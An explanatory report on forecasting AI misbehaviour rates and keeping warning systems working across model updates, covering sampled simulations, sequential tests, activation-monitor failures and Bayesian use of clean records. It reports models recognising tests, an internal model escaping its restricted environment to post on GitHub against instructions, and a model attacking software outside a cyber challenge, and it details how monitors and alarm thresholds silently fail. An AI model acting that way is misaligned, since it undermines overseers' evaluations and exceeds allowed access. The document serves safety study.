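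This check works only if the model writes down its suspicions, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Results were worse in purpose-built tests, where Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low misbehaviour rates in those tests were weak evidence about the model.

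### New abilities and very rare failures

The sampled openings limit what misbehaviour a simulation can reveal. If a developer adds a tool that makes payments, nobody will have asked for a payment in last month's conversations. Those conversations also reflect what users thought the old model could do. If people give a more capable model longer and riskier tasks, the simulation will contain too few such tasks.

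Greater persistence can also expose new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on its own for long periods. It had instructions to post some results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier.

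OpenAI's existing tests had not shown such behaviour, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards. The account does not mention deployment simulation. Replaying one short reply per conversation would probably have missed the behaviour, since it appeared only after long, repeated attempts.

A forecast that is accurate for ordinary use can still mislead about unusual situations. Astra received severe flags in 0.063% of the ordinary coding tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute placed it in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked software projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the rate on real systems could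 differ. But changing only the instructions changed the rate about thirtyfold, and a sample of past tasks may contain neither version of the challenge.

Simulations are too small to measure very rare failures reliably. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Extreme-value methods can estimate such risks by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for their share of real use.

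Checks after release can also miss rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misalignment. On their assumptions, this rules out new kinds that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. One assumption is that the audit catches every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour slightly rarer than 2.9 per 100,000 could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

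### Has anyone outside OpenAI checked the forecasts?

OpenAI developed the method, tested it on its own models and graded the results with another of its models. To make the test more credible, its researchers registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, reported all three sets of results and disclosed a correction that counted against their method. But outsiders cannot inspect the conversations or recalculate the rates.

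Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Press coverage, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, reports OpenAI's own figures. It gives the 92% figure for direction but omits that the simulation failed to beat the persistence baseline overall.

Outside researchers can replay WildChat conversations with any model the public can use. They usually cannot read a commercial model's raw chain of thought, but forecasts may be only slightly less accurate without it. When Williams and colleagues withheld the chain of thought from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

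Sheahan and Carroll used the same approach to rank 15 models from four developers. Their ranking almost matched that of Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, for the 11 models in both rankings (rank correlation 0.97). This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts how often models misbehave in use. Checking such forecasts requires misbehaviour rates from real conversations, which only the developers have for commercial chatbots.

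## Do warning systems still work after the model is updated?

A forecast made before release can be wrong, so developers also need to notice when a deployed model becomes more harmful. They can grade a sample of its replies, watch for changes in what users send, or run a monitor on the model's activations. Harm is most likely to change abruptly when the model is updated, but the update can also stop a monitor from working properly.

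### How many conversations does it take to notice a change?

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and an update doubles the rate to 20. The developer grades n conversations with the new version and raises an alarm if it finds more harmful ones than chance would explain. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rate has not changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Under a normal approximation, it needs

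n = (1.645·√p₀ + 0.842·√p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the old rate, p₁ is the new one, and the two constants are the points on the bell curve for 5% and 80%. Here n is about 80,000. The developer would expect 8 harmful conversations at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13. With counts this small the approximation is slightly off, and the exact risk of a false alarm is about 6%.

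Detecting an increase in a harmful behaviour requires a larger sample when the behaviour is rarer. If it occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, detecting a doubling takes about 80,000 conversations, or eight days for a developer that grades 10,000 a day. If it occurs in one in 10 million, detecting a doubling takes about 80 million conversations, or about 22 years at the same rate. A developer that updates the model every week would release the next version before even the eight-day test finished.

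These figures assume that the developer knows the old rate exactly. If the developer has to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, it needs about 185,000 conversations from each version. If the grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations per 100,000, the measured rate rises from 20 to 30 per 100,000 instead of from 10 to 20, and n grows from 80,000 to about 143,000. With the same grader and a baseline of one in 10 million, n would be about 60 billion, because false flags would outnumber real cases a thousand to one. The grader and its instructions must also stay the same, as in deployment simulation.

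### Checking every day without extra false alarms

A developer would prefer to check the results every day and act as soon as the evidence is strong, but repeating an ordinary 5% test makes false alarms much more likely. If each daily test uses only that day's conversations, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Testing all the data collected so far reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary test designed for a 10% false-alarm rate, and the rate quickly rose above 10% when they checked continuously. Dividing the permitted risk among the checks keeps the total within the limit but makes each test less likely to detect a real change. Under one of the divisions they tried, a total risk of 5% leaves only 0.03% for the tenth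 check.

Sequential tests, such as the classic one Abraham Wald published in 1945, allow continuous checking. In the doubling example, the developer starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 2 after each harmful conversation and by about 0.9999 after each harmless one, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at the doubled rate divided by its probability at the old rate. If the rate has not changed, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the developer checks. If the rate has doubled, the score reaches 20 after about 84,000 conversations on average, which is hardly more data than the single test needs.

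The developer should reset the score at every update. After 100,000 conversations at the old rate, with 10 harmful ones, the score would be about 0.05. Without a reset, it would have to grow more than 400-fold to reach 20, and detecting a doubling of the harmful rate would take about twice as long.

Wald's test requires the developer to specify both rates in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with two confidence limits. From labelled data collected before release, they calculate an upper limit U on the model's original error rate. After release, they calculate a lower limit L on its average error rate so far and update it as new labels arrive. The alarm sounds when

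L > U + ε,

where ε is the rise that the operator is willing to tolerate. If U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the risk of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most 5%. This holds however the data shift.

A shift counts as harmful only if it raises the error rate by more than the tolerance ε. Many shifts barely raise it, and a test that reacted to every change in the data would cause needless retraining. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and set ε at 10 percentage points, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them wasn't consistently harmful, although a person would probably notice those changes more.

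An error rate averaged over the whole deployment is slow to reflect a sudden change. If a model's error rate is 10% for 200 days and then jumps to 20%, the average does not reach 15% until day 400. Starting a new test at each update avoids this delay, but each test can raise a false alarm. With weekly updates and a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, an operator could get two or three false alarms a year.

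#### Fewer correct labels

These tests need correct labels, which are often expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few correct labels with many from a second model. Suppose the second model marks 12% of a large set of replies as wrong. On a small set that people have also checked, it marks 10% as wrong and they mark 13%. The combined estimate is 12% plus the 3-point difference, or 15%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model's labels are inaccurate, though inaccurate labels make it noisier.

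In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and the researchers introduced harder ones from step 200. Its average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. With one correct label and 15 machine labels per step, the alarm came about 220 steps later, at around step 500. With correct labels alone, it came at around step 530. The standard settings also allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm, and a stricter test would have been slower.

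The saving would probably be smaller for rare harm. If 10 in every 100,000 replies are harmful, a set of 500 correctly labelled replies has only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one, so it gives almost no information about which harmful replies the second model misses.

### Indicators that need no labels

Some methods need no labels after release and use only the inputs. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input. They use labelled data to choose a threshold that separates small errors from large ones. After release, they track the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the threshold and raise an alarm if it grows too much.

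The error predictor doesn't have to be accurate. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error, but the threshold still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. The researchers had created the shifts by removing groups from the training data and bringing them back later, so the deployed model was failing on recognisable kinds of input. The guarantee against false alarms also requires that inputs with small errors do not cross the threshold more often than before, which an operator cannot check without labels.

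*McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler indicator for models that predict failures in large computer systems. It applies a standard statistical test to the inputs that matter most to the model, and retrains the model only if those inputs have changed. Testing all the inputs tends to raise many false alarms, because many changes don't affect the predictions. On records of failing disks, experts had to label 260,000 fewer examples than with regular retraining, and accuracy was similar.

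Neither indicator can detect a change in the model's behaviour when the inputs stay the same. Suppose 2% of the messages to a chatbot ask about medicines, and an update makes the chatbot's answers to them more dangerous. If users keep asking the same questions, the share of risky inputs stays at 2% and no alarm sounds. The error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues would still predict the old model's errors. Retraining it requires labelled replies from the new model, so the method loses its main advantage when the operator needs it.

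A warning system can also raise a false alarm. At the start of a school year, a chatbot may receive many more homework questions, and a test for changed inputs may flag the shift even if the replies are as safe as before.

### What updates do to activation monitors

A monitor that reads activations can react to changes inside the model, but an update can change what the activations mean. Updates can also weaken monitors that read a model's chain of thought, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

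*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) tested whether monitors trained on one version of a model still work on the next. The monitors were linear probes, like those that predict a harmful reply before the model writes its first word. Duan trained them on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to 12 ways and left the monitors unchanged.

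Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. In these tests, quantization involved no further training. The other updates used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Each of the 2,520 results in the table comes from one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training run of the monitor.

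| Update | Results | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the original weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected the monitors, but fine-tuning often damaged them. The effect also depended on what a monitor was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the results for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse.

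The study tested only two models, so it can't show how common the problem is. The fine-tuning results come from eight separately trained adapters, and merging an adapter into the weights gave almost the same results as leaving it separate, so the 2,520 results are far from independent.

#### Predicting which monitors will fail

An operator with many monitors would like to know which ones to check first. Duan trained predictors to estimate how much a monitor's accuracy would fall after an update. They used information available before anyone tests the updated model, including the kind of update, the layer, the monitor's original accuracy and the arrangement of the old model's activations. Duan compared them with a baseline table of average falls in similar cases.

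For a family of updates absent from the training data, the predictor's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table. For an unseen model, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the table, a smaller gain than the margin Duan had set for success. The study had two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and forecast the other. The forecasts may help an operator decide which checks to run first, but a correlation of 0.72 is too low to justify skipping a check.

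#### Restoring the ranking

Fine-tuning had mostly moved, not destroyed, the information that the monitors used. New monitors that Duan trained on the updated models' activations typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC.

An easier repair needs no labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old monitor to the converted activations. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this method worked in all of them. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a monitor that started at 0.95. Typical results were much better than that standard required. For harmful requests, AUROC returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates.

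### A good ranking with the wrong alarm threshold

Other monitors kept nearly the same AUROC through larger changes to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in successor models, while AUROC on its main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Its probes used a layer chosen for accuracy, whereas Duan's results cover six fixed layers, which may explain part of the difference.

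But an operator also needs an alarm threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of those prompts trigger an alarm. If an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, AUROC stays the same, but 15% of harmless prompts now trigger an alarm.

Real updates can do almost exactly this. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for harmful-prompt monitors at a 1% false-alarm rate, then tested the monitors on 16 public model updates. Two updates were tested on two datasets, giving 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of them and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a check based on Duan's criteria would not have detected these changes.

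The false alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B v0.1, a base model, was replaced by its instruction-tuned version. At 100,000 harmless prompts a day, there would be about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

A fall in the detection rate is more dangerous. Between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. False alarms also became rarer, so an operator who only counted alarms might conclude that the new version was attracting less misuse.

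Some updates moved the threshold less. In four later training steps of two other model families, the false-alarm rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. Most of the large rises came from updates that turned a base model into an assistant, but the two groups of tests also formatted the prompts differently, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

#### Resetting the threshold

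Operators can detect most of these failures without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold and running them through the updated model. Shire and Kim did this and estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the prompts' scores. In the group made up mostly of base models turned into assistants, their method flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. Their method correctly left 90% of the other cases unflagged.

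Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought false alarms back to within 2% of their target in all nine comparisons in that group. But a new threshold can't make the monitor better at recognising harm. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise, the monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

Converting the updated model's activations into the old form, as Duan did, is often not enough to keep the false alarm rate on target. Shire and Kim found that with one common kind of map, the rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another kind it was off by that much in 13. An operator who repairs a monitor this way still has to check the threshold.

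Checking only harmless prompts leaves the detection rate unknown, and a change in detection can hide a change in harm. Suppose an update doubles the number of harmful prompts from 10 to 20 per 100,000, and the monitor's detection rate falls from 73.8% to 36.5%, as in the worse Mistral case. The monitor would catch about seven harmful prompts per 100,000 both before and after the update. To notice the drop in detection, the operator would also have to run stored harmful prompts through the new version. If the monitor predicts harmful replies, those prompts would need new labels.

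## How much does a clean safety record count after a change?

A clean record is a run of N uses without a failure. The rule of three turns it into an upper limit on the failure rate, but a developer deciding whether to keep a system running may prefer to know the chance that the next n uses will also be clean. That chance depends on the length of the record, what the developer had reason to believe beforehand, and whether the system has changed since.

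### How far ahead a clean record reaches

Suppose each use fails independently with the same unknown probability p. A simple starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first use. For a given p, the chance of N clean uses is (1 − p)^N, and averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(N + 1). The chance of N + n clean uses is 1/(N + n + 1) by the same calculation. Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next n uses are clean, given that the first N were:

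(N + 1)/(N + n + 1).

Setting this to 95% gives n = (N + 1)/19, so a forecast with 95% confidence reaches only about a nineteenth as far as the record. At 50% confidence, it reaches about as far as the record itself. After a million clean conversations, the formula gives these results:

| Further conversations | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 10,101 | 99% |
| 52,631 | 95% |
| 111,111 | 90% |
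| 1 million | 50% |
| 10 million | 9% |

A chatbot with 100,000 conversations a day would build this record of one million clean conversations in ten days. The developer could then be 95% confident that roughly the next 12 hours would also be clean, and 50% confident that the next ten days would be.

The formula treats all uses as alike, which rarely suits machine learning. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) object to a single failure probability because performance depends strongly on the situation. For example, a camera system is more likely to miss a pedestrian in heavy rain. They therefore keep a separate record for each kind of situation. If only 50 of the million conversations concerned drug overdoses, the 95% forecast for that subject would cover the next two conversations about it.

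The record must also contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records that count failures without giving their type can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They describe a log that stores the software version with every decision. Without the version, nobody can tell which part of a record belongs to the current software.

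### Believing that a fault is absent

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that the uniform prior is not a safe choice, although it looks pessimistic. Under this prior, the developer initially expects the system to fail half the time. But most of the prior probability is on high failure rates, which a few clean uses make very unlikely. After only 19 clean uses, the formula gives a 95% chance that the next one will be clean.

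The uniform prior also gives no weight to the possibility that the fault is absent and p is exactly zero. However long the record, the forecast therefore falls towards zero as n grows. Strigini and Povyakalo instead start with a probability P that the fault is absent. If the fault is present, it causes failures at some rate q. After N clean uses, the chance of n more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(N+n)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^N].

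The failure rate when the fault is present, q, is unknown, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest chance of a clean record in future. That value is moderate, because a fault with a high q would probably have caused a failure already, and one with a very low q would rarely cause one later. Suppose the probability that the fault is absent, P, is 90%, and the developer wants to forecast a second million conversations after a clean first million. The worst q is then about 0.7 failures per million conversations, which gives a 97% chance of a clean second million, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other assumption about q would give a lower forecast.

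This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with a few stated prior beliefs and the operating record. The assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior, which they could rarely justify.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future use that a forecast covers at the required confidence. They calculated how large P must be for different horizons. Applied to a million clean conversations and 95% confidence, their results are:

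| Prior belief that the fault is absent | Confidence horizon in conversations |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 |
| 82% | 1 million |
| 90% | 3 million |
| 93% | 10 million |
| nearly 95% | 100 million |

Forecasts over the longest horizons depend almost entirely on the developer's prior belief. To forecast behaviour over 100 times as much use as the record contains, the developer has to be nearly 95% sure before seeing the record, so a million clean conversations add very little.

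A single failure proves that the fault is present and reduces P to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that engineers normally withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after a failure that its design may have caused.

#### Where the belief could come from

An assessor might point to earlier products of the same process that ran for years without a fault, or to checks known to catch nearly all faults. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that such evidence is not widely available.

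For a language model, it is usually unreasonable to believe that p is exactly zero, because random sampling gives some probability to almost any reply. That belief is more plausible for simple software around the model. For example, an agent with read-only access to a folder can delete files there only if the permission system has a fault, which engineers can test for separately.

A weaker belief is that p lies below some tiny limit b. The forecast probability that the next n uses will all be clean can then never exceed (1 − b)^n, however long the clean record becomes. If b is one in 10 million, the forecast for the next million uses can't exceed about 90%. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend that verification continue during operation, so that the developer can justify a lower limit later.

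The belief can also be about a rate that engineers aimed for. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatal accident to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A classical calculation, similar to the rule of three, requires 275 million miles for 95% confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

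The difference comes from how far the odds have to move to reach 95% confidence, which is 19 to 1. The clean miles only have to roughly double the odds if the prior belief is 90%, or 9 to 1, but they have to multiply the odds by 171 if it is 10%, or 1 to 9. A high prior belief therefore shortens the test, but only as far as somebody can justify that belief.

### Confidence bootstrapping

No test before release can cover a system's whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had made over 62 million flights by 2014, while flight tests before certification might number only 1,000. The paper suggests that certification needs enough confidence only for the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs in that time, the record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet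 is larger.

Bishop and colleagues call this process confidence bootstrapping and calculate how large each stage may be. In their example of a test fleet, the assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is acceptably low and wants at least a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. Each stage may then be three times as large as the accident-free record before it.

1. One car drives for a month without an accident, which justifies three car-months.
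2. Three cars drive for the second month. The record is now four car-months, which justifies 12 more.
3. Nine cars drive for the third month. The record is now 13 car-months, which justifies another 39, or just over four months for nine cars.

The calculation treats an acceptably low accident rate as zero, so it is suitable only for an early period, here roughly the first 100 car-months.

The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing system reaches it sooner. If the horizon is three times the record and the number of users is constant, one clean year justifies three more. If the number of users instead grows by the same amount each month from zero, total use increases with the square of time, and the clean year justifies only √(3 + 1) − 1 = 1 more year. Sudden growth shortens the time to the horizon further. In one example, a fourfold increase in car production after five years reduces that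 time from 7.2 years to 4.5. A developer that opens a chatbot to a new group of users would face the same problem, and the kinds of questions might also change.

Bootstrapping limits how many people are exposed to an undiscovered fault, but the first stage still depends on the prior belief. If that belief was too optimistic, early users bear the risk, because the developer may discover the mistake only after an accident. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same. Bishop and colleagues say that it would apply to frequently upgraded cars only over the short periods between upgrades. Many chatbots also change often, so a new version may arrive before the developer has used much of the horizon.

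### What to do with the old record

After an update, the developer could discard the old record and start again with N = 0. This is safe, but rebuilding the record takes a lot of new evidence, and discarding the old one loses relevant information if the update was small. The developer could instead add the old and new records together, but this is justified only if the new version is certainly no worse than the old one.

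Zhao and colleagues calculated what happens between these extremes. They supposed that an old version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to show that it was as safe as human drivers. The number of clean miles the new version needs for the same claim depends on the belief that it is no worse:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Clean miles needed from the new version |
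|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If there is a 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one, more than a quarter of the original test must be repeated. If the doubt is 20%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is because there was 90% confidence that the old version had reached its design goal, whereas the case for the new one rests only on the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

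A very long clean record for the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. In the most pessimistic case, the 20% doubt is about the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not good enough. A very long clean record makes this possibility more likely because it is evidence that the old version was nearly perfect.

#### A stronger form of "no worse"

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this paradox with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. However safe the old version really was, the new one is no worse with probability φ. With this assumption, confidence in the new version rises as the old record grows. But even an unlimited clean record cannot raise it above φ until the new version has been used. If p is the highest acceptable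 failure rate, ε is the much lower rate that the developer aimed for, and the new version has had n clean uses, the limit is

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a new chatbot version gives a harmful reply in at most one conversation in 100,000. If ε is small enough to ignore and the old version has an unlimited clean record, the formula gives these requirements:

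| Belief that the new version is no worse | Clean conversations needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 80% | 156,000 |
| 50% | 294,000 |

Without a record from the old version, the rule of three requires about 300,000 clean conversations. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but the comparison is still useful. If the developer thinks the new version has an even chance of being worse, even a perfect record for the old version saves almost no testing.

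#### The August 2026 example

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either keeping or discarding an old record in full. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in a city in autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be there in spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as poor visibility in heavy traffic, make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones. The assessor is therefore 90% sure that the car will be no more likely to fail in summer.

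The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in it is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises confidence to 89.9%. More winter evidence adds little because the prior beliefs limit how high confidence can rise.

The paper also reports that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, which would mean a winter scenario counts about an eighth as much as a summer one. But this doesn't fit the rise in confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, which would take roughly 550 additional summer scenarios on the paper's assumptions. It is therefore uncertain how much a winter scenario should count.

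In the example, the operating context changes but the car and its software stay the same, so there is no retraining. The assessor can use weather and traffic records to compare the seasons. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### Is "no worse" a reasonable belief for language models?

The belief is easiest to defend if the update can only remove failures. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an added safety monitor that can intervene but otherwise leaves the system unchanged. The new system then fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too. A chatbot filter that only blocks replies comes close to this, at least if users don't change their questions in response. Removing an agent's permission to delete files is similar.

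Retraining offers no such guarantee, because it can change the reply to any query. In the comparison of agents from nine product families, the misbehaviour rate rose in four. If a developer relied only on this record, φ would be 5/9, and the new version in the chatbot example would need about 272,000 clean conversations. Some of those changes may have been chance, and a developer usually knows more about its own update, but the example shows how little a general history of mixed results can reduce the testing a new version needs.

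The belief that a change made behaviour no worse has to hold for each behaviour separately. If a developer tracks 20 behaviours and is 90% sure that each is no worse, and the uncertainties are independent, the chance that none is worse is only 12%. A perfect record for one behaviour can also mislead, as it would have for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1.

Tests of the new version can strengthen the belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations before release, libraries of tests for old failures, and training methods with safety constraints. Deployment simulation can play a similar role for chatbots, but it predicted the wrong direction for about one in six large changes, so a forecast of improvement would not justify near-certainty. Fresh test results are also direct evidence about the new version, so a developer who uses them to justify φ must not also count them in n.

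After most retraining, a developer can justify only a moderate φ and will need a substantial new record. The developer can still use the old record to decide which failures to test first.

### Why a falling trend is not enough

A developer with many past updates might argue that failures have been getting rarer and will continue to do so. Engineers make such forecasts with reliability-growth models. One of these models uses the curve a·t^b for the total number of failures after t hours. Zhao and colleagues used reliability-growth models on 51 months of Waymo's public records to forecast disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. They consider the forecasts useful for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

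Disengagements are an unreliable measure of danger, because a nervous driver may take over unnecessarily and an inattentive one may miss a real hazard. Drivers may also trust a car more as it improves and watch it less closely, so disengagements could fall partly because of poorer supervision.

Even when failures are counted accurately, the trend describes past versions of the system, while public safety depends on the latest version, which may be worse. The fitted curve doesn't reflect that version until something fails. Suppose the curve puts total failures after t hours at t^0.5. After 10,000 hours there have been 100 failures, and the current rate is one per 200 hours. If the next update raises the rate tenfold, the curve still predicts about one failure per 200 hours, but the true rate is one per 20.

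This error matters less for planning. A manager deciding how many test drivers to hire next year needs a total over many updates, in which good and bad ones partly cancel out. If the estimate is wrong, the company can hire more drivers. A decision to let a particular version operate without a driver depends on that version alone, so other updates can't offset the error.

Zhao and colleagues would let a growth model set the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference, but only if the model's predictions at 99% confidence had first proved correct about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high levels of confidence.

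### How rules treat changes to an assessed system

Regulators have long relied on "no worse" arguments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite "globally at least equivalent" in transport safety and "substantial equivalence" in the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices. They note that these principles do not specify how much weight a "no worse" judgement should have once new evidence arrives.

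For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the developer describes the planned changes, explains how it will retrain and test the device, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. So even if the old version has a clean record, the new version must pass tests against criteria fixed in advance.

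Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which governs these plans, also limits chains of comparisons. To show that another device is substantially equivalent, a company must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one later changed under the plan.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers will have to show in a conformity assessment that a system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

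Most updates to general chatbots fall outside both sets of rules, because these chatbots are usually neither medical devices nor high-risk systems under the Act. For systems the EU rules cover, an unplanned retraining with the same intended purpose requires a new assessment only if it affects compliance. The provider can't tell from the old version's clean record whether it does, so it has to test the retrained system to find out.

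## How fast does uncertainty grow as the forecast reaches further ahead?

A developer can test a retrained version of a system once it exists, but a forecast for next year also covers versions that nobody has trained yet. The forecast's margin of error has to allow for gradual changes in how people use the system and for every update made before then. A simple model shows how these two sources of uncertainty add up.

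### A model with drift and jumps

The model uses the natural logarithm of the misbehaviour rate, so that doubling and halving are steps of equal size in opposite directions. This logarithm moves a little every week, because users and their conversations change, and jumps at each update. Every move is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, independent of the others. The weekly moves have variance σ² and the jumps have variance τ². Variances of independent moves add, so after h weeks and k updates the total variance is

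V = hσ² + kτ².

This is a persistence forecast, meaning that its central estimate is the current rate. The future rate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of exp(1.96√V) of the current rate.

This example uses illustrative values of σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.4, and a current rate of 10 per 100,000 replies. The rate typically rises or falls by a factor of about 1.1 in a week and about 1.5 at an update.

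| Horizon | Updates | V | 95% range, factor either way | 95% range per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 6.8 to 15 |
| 4 weeks | 1 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 4.2 to 24 |
| 26 weeks | 0 | 0.26 | 2.7 | 3.7 to 27 |
| 26 weeks | 4 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 1.6 to 64 |
| 52 weeks | 8 | 1.80 | 14 | 0.7 to 139 |

One update adds as much variance as 16 weeks of drift. A developer who wants a 95% range within a factor of two either way can forecast about 12 weeks ahead if there is no update, but cannot forecast past an update.

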